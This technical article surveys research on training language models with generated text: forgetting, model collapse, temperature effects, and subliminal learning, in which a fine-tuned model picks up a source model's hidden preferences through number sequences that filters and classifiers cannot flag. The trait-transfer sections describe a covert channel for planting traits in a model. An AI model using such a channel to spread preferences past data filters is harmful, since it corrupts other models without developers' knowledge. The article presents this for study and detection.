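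A further experiment suggests why it works. The researchers invented place names and taught the model which country each one was in. Some names mixed pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. After a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by up to 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently interferes with what the model has learned about Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly.

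The disturbance was also visible inside the model. In runs with 10,000 invented places, they measured how far the model's internal representations of real places had drifted from their starting point, using one minus the cosine similarity. A drift of 5% on this measure does not mean that 5% of facts were forgotten. In all runs, drift reached about 5% while the model learned the format. It then rose to about 11% with ordinary SFT on realistic names, but stayed near 5% with SFT on codes and with self-distillation on realistic names.

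Penalising changes in the parameters themselves didn't help in the same way. It left forgetting near 10 points in this experiment, while a stronger penalty slowed the learning of new facts.

On ordinary instruction data, the output penalty cut the loss of old facts from 7.4 points to 1.7 and slightly improved response ratings. So a developer who needs to train on human answers word for word can use the penalty to reduce the forgetting that usually comes with them.

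### What a source model passes on

When another model writes the targets, the learner picks up that model's style and any ability the examples convey. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's responses. Human raters judged the fine-tuned models' responses nearly as good as ChatGPT's, but on tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models improved little at tasks that the training examples didn't cover well.

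Imitation works better when the teacher's text includes the method as well as the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model fine-tuned on the long reasoning of a much larger one, solves about 55% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. Training on a teacher's reasoning can also make a model's responses less varied, as it did in the Olmo 3 line trained on reasoning from two teacher models.

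A source can also transmit traits that aren't apparent in its text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that wasn't a correctly formatted list. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the lists. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on lists from a model that hadn't been given the instruction.

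For several animals, the first copy named the animal as its favourite more often than the control did. The effect was stronger for politicians. After training on numbers from a Trump-admiring model, one Qwen2.5 7B model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Filtering could hardly have prevented this, because a simple classifier trained to tell one animal-loving model's numbers from the control's scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

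The effect did not hold for every animal or model. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers generated by models that favored those animals. Transfer was weaker in Gemma than in Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none.

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem from the original work that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the source and the learner start with the same parameters, and fine-tuning then moves the source's parameters by a small amount Δ. For any input, the two models' outputs now differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. One small training step to match the source's outputs (with squared error, for simplicity) moves the learner by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and the source's own is

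Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the learner never moves away from the source, whatever the input is about. If the two started from different parameters, the learner would have a different J, and the overlap could be negative. The theorem explains the effect only loosely, though. Its proof covers one small step, and in the animal experiments an instruction changed the source's behaviour while its parameters stayed the same.

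The signal seems to be concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that, in sequences from a model told to love owls, five tokens per sequence accounted for about 67% of the total shift in log probability that the preference caused.

Researchers disagree about when the transfer occurs. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

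Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attribute the weak results at low ranks to using one learning rate for all ranks. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest rank transferred the preference most. With 25,800 number sequences from a model that favoured cats, training a rank-1 LoRA addition made the learner name the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the parameters. With 500,000 sequences, training all the parameters also transferred the preference strongly, so LoRA isn't necessary for the effect. They chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so a typical training run might show less.

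Penalties on parameter changes also increased the transfer, and they did little to prevent forgetting in the factual experiments. This makes them a poor choice when the source and the learner are related. The KL penalty did protect old facts, but a stronger KL penalty also increased transfer in a related experiment with DPO, so it may not be safe here either.

Using a source from a different model family reduces the risk, because transfer through numbers is weak between unrelated models, but it doesn't remove the risk for ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, preferences passed between different models through answers to everyday instructions, even after a filter had removed every answer it connected with the preference. Feng and colleagues cite later work that found faint clues in the wording, which careful readers could often identify.

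The most direct check is to train a small model on the generated text and a control model on text from an unmodified source, then compare their behaviour. The test should include the system prompt used in training. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a model named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers with that prompt and 13% with no system prompt. The test should also use the planned training method and amount of data, since a small pilot could miss a trait that appears at full scale.

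### When self-written targets hurt

A hint improves the text a model writes, but the model won't have the hint when it later answers alone. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, show how much damage this can do. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve mathematics problems, either alone or with a full correct solution in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other:

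| Training targets | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Correct responses written alone | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct responses written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

All the targets were correct and written by the model, but training on the ones it wrote with the solution in view cut its scores on both AIME tests by more than half. Those responses averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 12,000 for responses written without the solution. On a sample of hard problems, seeing the solution also reduced expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "maybe" from 183 per response to 9. A model that is given the answer does not need to express doubt or backtrack, and after training on such responses it does so less even on problems that require it.

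Shorter responses alone might explain the fall, so the researchers ran a separate test in which reinforcement learning penalised ten words that express doubt. Responses again became shorter and worse, although the decline was smaller. Losing expressions of doubt therefore seems to be at least part of the cause.

Kim and colleagues found the same harm when a teacher given the full solution supervised the learner's own text. The harm was smaller when the hint included only the final write-up, without the reasoning. The variety of training problems also matters. This kind of training had worked well in published results on chemistry questions, but those results used the same six types of problem for training and testing. A developer who tests only on problems like the training ones could miss the damage.

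This probably explains why Shenfeld and colleagues' reasoning model improved on medical questions. Its demonstrations contained answers without reasoning, and both training and testing stayed within one field. Gkountouras and colleagues also improved a model's mathematics by showing the teacher one of the model's own majority solutions. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 76.5% on the 83 problems, and from 32.5% to 39.5% on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set. Training lasted only about a dozen updates, and a third pass reversed the gain added by the second. The method also worsened results on problems where the majority was confidently wrong.

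A reference can also pull a model's wording away from its own style. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation*, had Llama 3.2 3B rewrite reference solutions to mathematics problems, then measured how probable the rewrites were under the same model without the reference. Very improbable passages made up 12% of the text for the easiest problems and 31% for the hardest. Training on the easy rewrites helped, but training on the hardest ones lowered overall accuracy by 7%. A model that can't solve a problem itself has to rely on the reference, so its rewrite is hardly self-written.

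Removing every improbable token would also remove the reasoning steps the model needs to learn. The researchers instead took the six tokens the model ranked highest when given the reference, and picked the highest-ranked one that also had a probability above 0.2 without it. If none qualified, they used the top-ranked token. This method did better than plain rewriting on mathematics and also on programming, where plain rewriting had made the Llama model worse.

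### Weighing preservation against correction

Training targets close to the model's own distribution cause small updates, so they protect existing abilities. But if the model writes differently from people, those targets will also differ from human writing. To correct one of the model's habits, a target must be at least somewhat improbable under that model.

The KL penalty shows the trade-off exactly. If training fits human shares p and penalises departures from the earlier model's shares q with weight λ, at temperature 1, the best distribution is

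(p + λq) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 1, Model 1 would end up answering red 65% of the time, halfway between its original 80% and the human 50%, and its collision ratio would fall from 1.75 to 1.29 rather than to 1. The developer could apply the penalty only on prompts where the old behaviour is worth keeping, and let the model learn the human responses on the rest. Kaplan and colleagues applied their penalty to the training examples themselves, so this variant would need to be tested separately.

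Studies of forgetting mostly measure correctness, so the evidence that self-written targets preserve a model's style is indirect. Shenfeld and colleagues report difficulty using their method to change how a model writes, for instance to make it reason step by step when it didn't before. The method also led some student models to begin responses with phrases like "Based on the text", which they copied from a teacher that had been given a text. In contrast, fine-tuning on human text removed most of the measured differences between GPT-4o's social media posts and human posts, and brought the variety of small models' survey answers close to the human level.

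The aim should therefore decide the target:

| Aim | Suitable targets | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Human style or variety, as in simulated users and survey answers | Human responses from many authors | Old abilities, safety |
| A new skill or new facts in a capable model, with its style unchanged | The model's rewrites, or a teacher copy that sees a demonstration | Phrases copied from the hint, whether the model learned enough |
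| New facts in fixed wording | The original answers, with a KL penalty towards an earlier copy | Old facts, unwanted habits that the penalty preserves |
| An ability the model lacks | A stronger model's responses, with its working and wide coverage of tasks | Variety, hidden traits if the models are related |
| Better reasoning on varied problems | Correct solutions written without the answer in view, though these may add little, or reinforcement learning | Unfamiliar problems, expressions of doubt |

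## Why repeated training on generated text changes a distribution

On average, training a model on its own responses has no effect. A full loop of generating responses and training the next model on them would also leave the model unchanged if the software sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities and drew unlimited responses, and the next model fitted them perfectly. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes this kind of self-imitation as an identity operation. Real loops meet none of these three conditions, and each failure changes the distribution in a different way.

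### Random loss

Suppose the software samples from the unmodified probabilities and the next model fits perfectly, but each round has only n responses. The next model's share for an answer is the fraction of the n responses that gave it. If the current share is p, the next one is p on average, with variance p(1 − p)/n. The average of its square is p² plus that variance. Adding this up over all the answers, the collision probability C rises on average to C + (1 − C)/n. Diversity, D = 1 − C, therefore shrinks by the same factor every round:

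average Dₜ = D₀ (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

People's answers in the colour example (red 50%, blue 30%, green 20%) have a diversity of 0.62. With ten responses a round, average diversity falls to 0.22 after ten rounds. With 1,000 responses a round, it is still 0.61 after ten rounds and takes about 693 rounds to halve.

Biologists call this process genetic drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) and *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) both show that this loop is exactly the standard model of drift in a finite population.

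The shares stay the same only on average over many loops. In any single loop, they change at random until one answer reaches 100%, and after that nothing can change. Because the average stays the same, the chance that red is the only answer left must equal its starting share, 50%. Green takes over in 20% of loops, although it began as the least common answer. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result.

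Total collapse is slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) puts it at around n rounds, or about a million for the Wikipedia text in its example. Rare answers disappear much sooner. An answer with a share of 0.1% is missing from 1,000 responses with probability

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

and a model that reproduces the observed shares can never give it again. If Lₜ is the chance that the answer has gone by round t, then Lₜ₊₁ is about exp(Lₜ − 1), which gives 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Overall diversity falls by only 1% in those ten rounds, so a developer who tracks the collision ratio alone would miss the loss.

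Riis ran this kind of loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. After twelve rounds in which generated text replaced the whole corpus, 41% to 47% of the vocabulary survived, but only 17% to 21% of the three-word sequences did. Fewer sequences survived because a sequence is lost unless its words appear together again, even if each word survives elsewhere. When a sequence was missing, the model fell back on shorter contexts, which made its prose more generic.

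Neural networks rarely give an unseen answer a probability of exactly zero. In Gilestro's experiments, small sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen. They lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts, but they also kept producing errors. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, 2025) likewise finds that a prior, which acts like a few imaginary observations, may prevent collapse in a broad family of statistical models. However, a prior can also introduce bias. If developers add one imaginary response per colour to the ten real ones, no colour can disappear for good, but red's average share falls from 50% to 46% after one round and 38% after five, and continues to fall towards one third.

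The formula also assumes that each round uses new random draws. Software usually generates these from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. *Break Step* (2026) shows that reusing the same draws in every round pushes the errors in the same direction, so a phrase the draws happen to favour becomes more and more common. Over 25 rounds, independent errors partly cancel and add up to about five times the error of one round, while equal errors in the same direction would add up to 25 times. The paper's remedy is to give each request its own seed.

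### How many human responses offset random loss

If a developer adds m new human responses to the n generated ones in every round, diversity no longer falls to zero. Gilestro derives the level at which it settles:

D = D(human) × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

When m is much smaller than n, the fraction is close to 2m/(2m + 1), which doesn't depend on n. One human response per round keeps about two thirds of human diversity and ten keep about 95%, whether the model contributes a thousand responses or a million. Protection against random loss therefore depends on the number of human responses and hardly at all on their share of the training set.

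Capturing rare answers takes far more human responses. An answer that makes up 0.1% of human responses appears in only about 1% of samples of ten responses, and in 63% of samples of 1,000. How the real data is spread across topics also matters. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and found that when all the real data went to one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same amount of data covered all ten.

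### Temperature

Even with unlimited samples and a perfect fit, sampling at a temperature T other than 1 changes the distribution. It raises each share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The next model learns these new shares as its distribution at temperature 1, so sampling from it at T raises them to the power 1/T again. After t rounds, the original shares have the exponent 1/Tᵗ.

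With two answers, the rescaling cancels out of the odds. A 60 to 40 split has odds of 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.7, the first round raises these to 1.5^(1/0.7), or 1.78, which is a 64 to 36 split:

| Round | Exponent | Odds | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 60 to 40 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.78 | 64 to 36 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.29 | 70 to 30 |
| 3 | 2.92 | 3.26 | 77 to 23 |
| 4 | 4.16 | 5.41 | 84 to 16 |
| 5 | 5.95 | 11.2 | 92 to 8 |

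After ten rounds, the less common answer would appear about once in 1.7 million responses. A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect. Five rounds at a temperature of 1.3 would change the same split to 53 to 47.

Human data stop this process partway. Suppose half of each round's data are human, with the original 60 to 40 split. If x is the larger answer's share in the current model and S(x) is that share after sampling at 0.7, the next model's share is

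0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × S(x)

In the first round, S(0.6) is 0.641, so the new share is 0.620. In the second, S(0.620) is 0.669 and the share becomes 0.634. The share reaches 0.654 after five rounds and settles at 0.661, where the human half of the data lowers it as much as sampling raises it. A user who also samples at temperature 0.7 will see the more common answer 72% of the time.

The result depends strongly on the human share:

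| Human share of each round's data | Where the larger answer settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 50% | 66% |

Ten human responses among 1,000 would protect almost all the diversity against random loss, but at temperature 0.7 the smaller answer would still end up with 0.4% instead of 40%. Protection against a systematic tilt depends on the share of human data, not the absolute number. The table assumes that this share stays constant, but it would fall every round if developers kept adding generated text to the same human data.

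*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that, in a more general loop, low temperature eventually reduces some answers to zero probability, and high temperature eventually makes all answers equally likely. According to the paper, this holds even with a limited amount of outside data in each round. In the two-answer loop, a constant share of human data does prevent the less likely answer from disappearing, but with 1% human data its probability stays only just above zero.

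Sampling at a temperature close to 1 has a large effect if every round of training repeats it. Nine rounds at 0.9 have the same effect as one round at 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compared sampling methods over ten generations of small language models trained only on generated text. Temperature 0.9 produced the most repetitive text, with 70% less diversity in both models tested. Methods without randomness, such as always taking the most likely token, caused the most severe collapse overall. The damage came quickly and then levelled off, as expected when little variety is left to remove. Unmodified sampling gave mixed results, but it did the least harm to one model, SmolLM2.

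The best-known collapse experiment also involved a strong tilt toward probable text. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. The experiment therefore can't show how fast random loss alone would degrade a language model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search.

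### Sharpening whole responses

For responses longer than one token, the table applies to each next-token choice separately. Sharpening the probabilities of whole responses instead can make a different opening the most likely. Suppose a response opens with A 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and with B 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. Sampling each token at temperature 0.7 raises A's share to 64%. But each complete response that starts with A has a probability of only 6%, while the one that starts with B has 40%. Raising these probabilities to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling them lowers A's total share to 40%.

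In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) derive the general rule that sharpening whole responses, compared with lowering the token-level temperature, favours openings with more predictable continuations. Typicality bias and rewards for responses to which the model already gives high probability both sharpen whole responses, so they can remove open-ended openings that low-temperature sampling would favour.

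### Top-p truncation

In the tree example, top-p sampling at 0.9 removes birch and yew in the first round. The next round removes nothing, because oak and maple together then hold only 81.5% of the probability, so pine is still needed to reach 90%.

Removing one answer can cause another to be removed in the next round. If five answers have shares of 50%, 25%, 12%, 8% and 5% and top-p is 0.9, the first round removes the 5% answer. The top three then hold 91.6%, so the second round removes the fourth. The process stops only when every remaining answer has a share above 1 − p, so at most nine answers can remain at top-p 0.9 and at most nineteen at 0.95. This limit applies at each token position, so longer responses can still vary widely.

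If half of each round's training data comes from humans, birch settles immediately at 3% and yew at 1%, half their shares in the human data. The model can still produce both, but a user who samples with top-p at 0.9 will never see them.

Truncation does more damage when something else is sharpening the distribution. At temperature 0.7, the larger answer in the 60 to 40 split passes 90% in the fifth round. Top-p at 0.9 would then delete the smaller answer, which would otherwise still have 8%.

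### Limits of the model class

A model may be unable to represent its training distribution, no matter how much data it has. Riis shows that minimising cross-entropy then leads to the closest distribution the model can represent, measured by KL divergence from the training text.

Suppose people answer "salt and pepper" half the time and "fish and chips" the other half, but a model can only choose the two nouns independently. Its best fit gives 25% to each of four combinations, including "salt and chips". The nouns in its generated text are independent, so the next model can fit that text perfectly, and the distribution stops changing. Shumailov and colleagues also point out that this kind of error, on its own, arises only in the first generation.

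The distribution can keep changing if the limitation varies from round to round. Han (2026), in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in several blanks at once, choosing each token independently of the others in the same step. If the software always groups the same positions, the links between them disappear in one round and nothing changes after that. If it groups positions at random, each round weakens different links. With four tokens per step in blocks of 32, a weak link between two positions in a block keeps 90% of its strength each round. If half the data are real, the link settles at 91% of its original strength.

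Han also trained two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, for four rounds on their own answers to school mathematics problems. The average position of the first end marker moved from token 199 to 47 in LLaDA and from 170 to 53 in Dream, although text continued after it. Han then sampled the newly trained models one token at a time, which avoids the independence error, so any remaining difference from the training text had to come from learning. In the first round, learning error moved the marker about as far as parallel sampling did. Replacing half the data with real answers preserved most of the links between positions in LLaDA but didn't stop the marker from moving.

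Learning can also add its own systematic bias, which compounds over rounds as the effect of temperature does. Gilestro trained an image generator on its own output. Each round, it produced more of the most common kinds of image, and within fifteen rounds it went from producing thirty kinds to one. Mixing in about 10% real data preserved all thirty.

### Removing the causes one at a time

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested these explanations on a language model in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode off, answer 3,000 factual questions at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, with at most 32 tokens per answer. They then fine-tuned the model on its own answers in two passes and had the new model answer the same questions, for five rounds in all.

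Unlike a loop that leaves the model unchanged on average, this standard loop truncates and trains on each sampled answer twice. The researchers removed each of these two differences and measured the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities on its own answers. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when the model is certain of the next token.

| Training and sampling | Entropy kept per round | Left after four rounds |
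|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 | 0.795 | 40% |
| Two passes, no truncation | 0.856 | 54% |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 0.944 | 79% |
| One pass, no truncation | 1.003 | 101% |

On a logarithmic scale, the second pass accounts for about 70% of the entropy loss and truncation for about 30%, though these shares vary slightly depending on which the researchers removed first. Fewer training steps don't explain why a single pass preserves more entropy. Training twice on a random half of the answers took the same number of steps as a single pass over all of them, but the model kept only 0.881 of its entropy per round.

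The second pass does so much harm because the loss of diversity grows with the square of how far training moves the model's probabilities. If training moves them a fraction s of the way towards one sampled answer, each answer's probability stays the same on average, but expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − s². One pass that moves them a fifth of the way reduces expected diversity by 4%. A second pass over the same answer brings the total movement to 36% and the total loss to 13%. One pass over each of two independently sampled answers would reduce diversity by only 8%. This is random loss again, since the training set had 3,000 answers but only one for each question.

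Truncation became more severe as the model sharpened. The sampler chose the most likely token whenever that token had a probability of at least 95%. This happened at 73% of token positions at the start and 90% after five rounds.

The loop barely changed the model's overall accuracy, which went from 57.3% to 56.7% on 600 multiple-choice questions from a different dataset. The probability that a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one went from 0.711 to 0.704, which is within the noise. But among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 87% to 80%.

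Even when entropy stayed stable, the model did not stay calibrated, so its confidence no longer matched its accuracy. The original model was far too confident, averaging 96%, so the researchers first corrected it with a temperature and then applied the same correction after round five. The standard loop ended 4.9 percentage points overconfident. The loop with one pass and no truncation, which had kept entropy flat, ended 7.3 points underconfident. Of these three, the loop with one pass and truncation ended closest to the starting point, at 1.7 points underconfident.

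Replacing half the answers with the datasets' reference answers had an even larger effect. Entropy roughly tripled over four rounds, and the model ended 19 points underconfident. These reference answers came from a different distribution than the model's own, unlike the human data in the 60 to 40 example, which pull the model back to where it began.

Most of the shift in confidence is easy to correct. In each round, the researchers chose a temperature that returned the model's average entropy on the test questions to that of the calibrated starting model. This method doesn't require correct answers, yet for the standard loop it worked almost as well as fitting the temperature to them. Adjusting the temperature corrects the reported confidence but can't recover answers that the training data no longer contains.

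The entropy result is strong evidence about the mechanism, although each of the two rows without truncation comes from a single run. The answers were short and factual, and the researchers didn't measure the variety of longer responses. For a similar loop, the result supports two simple precautions, which are sampling without truncation and training on each generated answer only once.

### Predicting the direction of change

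A developer can predict the direction of a loop by working out on paper how one round's sampling settings and fitting method would change a known distribution, given unlimited samples. If the distribution stays the same, only random loss from finite sampling remains. This loss has no preferred direction and halves diversity in about 0.7n rounds, where n is the number of independent responses to the same prompt. If the distribution changes, applying the round again on paper shows whether the change continues. A limit like the independent nouns has no further effect in the second round, but a temperature below 1 keeps pushing the distribution in the same direction, however many samples are used.

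A small but consistent shift eventually outweighs random sampling error. At temperature 0.98, a 60 to 40 split moves 0.2 percentage points toward the more common response in the first round, while the typical random error with 1,000 responses is 1.5 points. The shift becomes the larger effect after about thirty rounds because it accumulates in one direction, while random errors partly cancel. With 100,000 responses per round, the shift is larger from the first round.

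A developer can distinguish random loss from a systematic tilt by running the loop several times with different seeds and at two sample sizes. Random loss favours different answers in different runs and is slower with the larger sample, while a systematic tilt favours the same answers in every run, at about the same speed for both sample sizes.

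## How the design of a training loop decides whether quality holds

A developer who repeatedly trains models on generated text has to decide whether to replace the old text or add to it, how much human text to keep, which weights to start each round from, and how to sample. Researchers first reported that such loops damage a model within a few rounds. Later researchers found little or no damage, mostly because they made different choices.

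### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the human text reduced it from 115 to 34. They then had the model write 64 tokens after every 64-token block of the training text, trained the next model on the result, and repeated the process for nine rounds.

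When generated text replaced all the original human text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth round, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each round also included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. However, those runs also used ten training passes instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping original text.

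The researchers suspected that repeated phrases might be the cause, so they penalised repetition. This made the models worse, and perplexity rose to about twice the original. They concluded that collapse is inevitable, but their proofs assume that each model trains only on the previous model's output.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2023) found that image generators trained on their own output progressively lost quality or diversity unless each round of training included enough fresh real data.

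Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, fine-tuned OPT-350M for six rounds on each of three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. Each round started with a fresh copy of the base model and trained it for five passes over the previous model's output. The outputs became less varied in words, meaning and sentence structure, most of all in the more creative tasks.

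These language experiments made at least five passes over each generated set. In the later Qwen3 experiment, a second pass alone accounted for about 70% of the lost entropy, so repeated passes may have caused part of the early damage too. Guo and colleagues replaced the data each round for simplicity and justified this by citing the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' work, which had reported that collapse was weaker but still unavoidable when models trained on all the accumulated text.

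### Adding text instead of replacing it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim directly by training small language models from random weights on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new set of the same size, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment measures how well a loop preserves its original data, whether or not people wrote it.

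These are the losses on original stories that the researchers kept out of training:

| Model and temperature | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters), 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters), 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 (126 million parameters), 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

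Under replacement at temperature 1, GPT-2's perplexity tripled by the tenth model. Under accumulation, its loss fell slightly by the fourth.

The fourth accumulation model had four times as much training data as the fourth replacement model. To check whether this difference explained the result, the researchers also tested replacement with generated sets that grew to the same size as the accumulated data. Loss still rose, to 2.18, so keeping the original stories mattered.

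The lower loss under accumulation doesn't show that generated stories taught the model anything new. Other runs used only a fifth of the original stories. One pass over these gave a loss of 2.56, and adding three generated sets to that pass lowered it to 2.28. But three passes over the original stories alone gave 1.99, with less computation. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) raises a related objection, citing work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulation produced a worse final model than training on real data alone.

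Accumulation also worked less well for images of faces. The error grew slowly over the rounds, and glasses and accessories became rarer in the generated faces. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so it had lost the tendency to generate them more than the ability.

### Where π²/6 comes from

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns the weights from T real examples with random noise of variance σ². Its expected squared error is

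c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Each model then generates new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise. Let eₙ be the difference between the nth model's weights and the true weights, and let uₙ be the error that the noise in the nth dataset would cause on its own.

Under replacement, the new model inherits the whole of the previous error and adds its own:

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ + uₙ₊₁

The noise is independent from round to round, so the expected squared errors add up to c × n.

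Under accumulation, the new model fits n earlier datasets, whose combined fit has error eₙ, and one new dataset, whose own fit would have error eₙ + uₙ₊₁. Because the inputs are the same each time, the overall fit is the average:

eₙ₊₁ = [n eₙ + (eₙ + uₙ₊₁)] / (n + 1) = eₙ + uₙ₊₁ / (n + 1)

The noise from round n is therefore divided by n, and its contribution to the squared error by n². The total is

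c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has, so accumulation can make the expected error at most about 64% larger than the first model's.

The same reasoning gives the error for other designs, as a multiple of c. The figures for doubling data and for 10% human data are approximate:

| Design | Tenth model | Hundredth model |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, same amount each round | 10 | 100 |
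| Replacement, amount grows by T each round | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Replacement, amount doubles each round | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Replacement, but 10% of each round is new human data | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Accumulation | 1.5 | 1.6 |

When the amount of data grows by T each round, the error still increases without limit, but only logarithmically. Doubling it each round is fast enough to stop the increase. This agrees with the more general result in *Context Collapse* that simple models collapse unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data remains in the training set.

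None of these designs improves on the first model, because generated answers contain no information about the true weights beyond what was in the first dataset. Training on a hundred accumulated datasets, 99 of them generated, leaves the error at 1.6c, whereas a hundred times as much human data would have reduced it to about 0.01c.

### Bias under accumulation

The π²/6 bound covers random errors, which partly cancel. Suppose every generated dataset also shifts the weights by the same amount b. Under replacement, the total shift is 9b by the tenth model and 99b by the hundredth. Under accumulation, each shift is divided by the number of datasets, so the total is

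b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This comes to 1.9b by the tenth model and 4.2b by the hundredth, and it never stops growing.

Sampling at low temperature causes this kind of shift. If two answers start with a 60 to 40 split, and every round adds as much text sampled at temperature 0.7 as there was in the original data, the more common answer reaches 71% after ten rounds and about 88% after a hundred, assuming unlimited samples and perfect fitting. If each round's text replaces the earlier data instead, the less common answer has practically disappeared after ten rounds.

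This may explain why accumulation seemed to work even at temperature 0.3 in the TinyStories experiment. The original stories still made up a quarter of the fourth model's training set, and four models are too few to reveal a slow drift. Loss on the original stories also doesn't measure how varied the model's own stories are.

The amount of generated data added each round also matters. Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which accumulating data failed to prevent collapse. Accumulation seems to have failed only when each round added twice as much generated data as the whole existing set. The newest data then makes up two thirds of the training set, so any bias in it compounds almost as fast as it would if the new data replaced the old.

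### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob and colleagues argue that even a small fixed share of generated text in the training data can stop a model from improving with more data, an effect they call strong model collapse. Xie and Hu also report that a small share can have this effect, and that larger models tend to amplify it.

Linear regression shows how this could happen. Suppose a share s of the training examples comes from a source model whose weights are wrong by Δ. With unlimited data, the new model's weights will be wrong by sΔ, which leaves a squared error of s²‖Δ‖². More data with the same mixture reduces random error but not this error.

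How soon the limit matters depends on the source. If the source model's only error came from training on T₀ human examples, its squared error is about σ²d/T₀. The new model's random error falls to the level of the permanent error when it has about

T = T₀ / s²

examples. With 10% generated data, that is 100 times the source's training set, and with 1%, it is 10,000 times. A source with a consistent bias has a larger Δ, so the limit arrives sooner.

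Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether error keeps falling as data increases, so both can be right. A developer can test for strong collapse by training small models on several amounts of data, with and without the generated text. If the two loss curves separate as the data grows, the generated text is limiting progress.

### How much human text is enough

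In the regression example, suppose a share h of every round's data is new human data and the rest comes from the latest model. The squared error then settles at about

c / [h(2 − h)]

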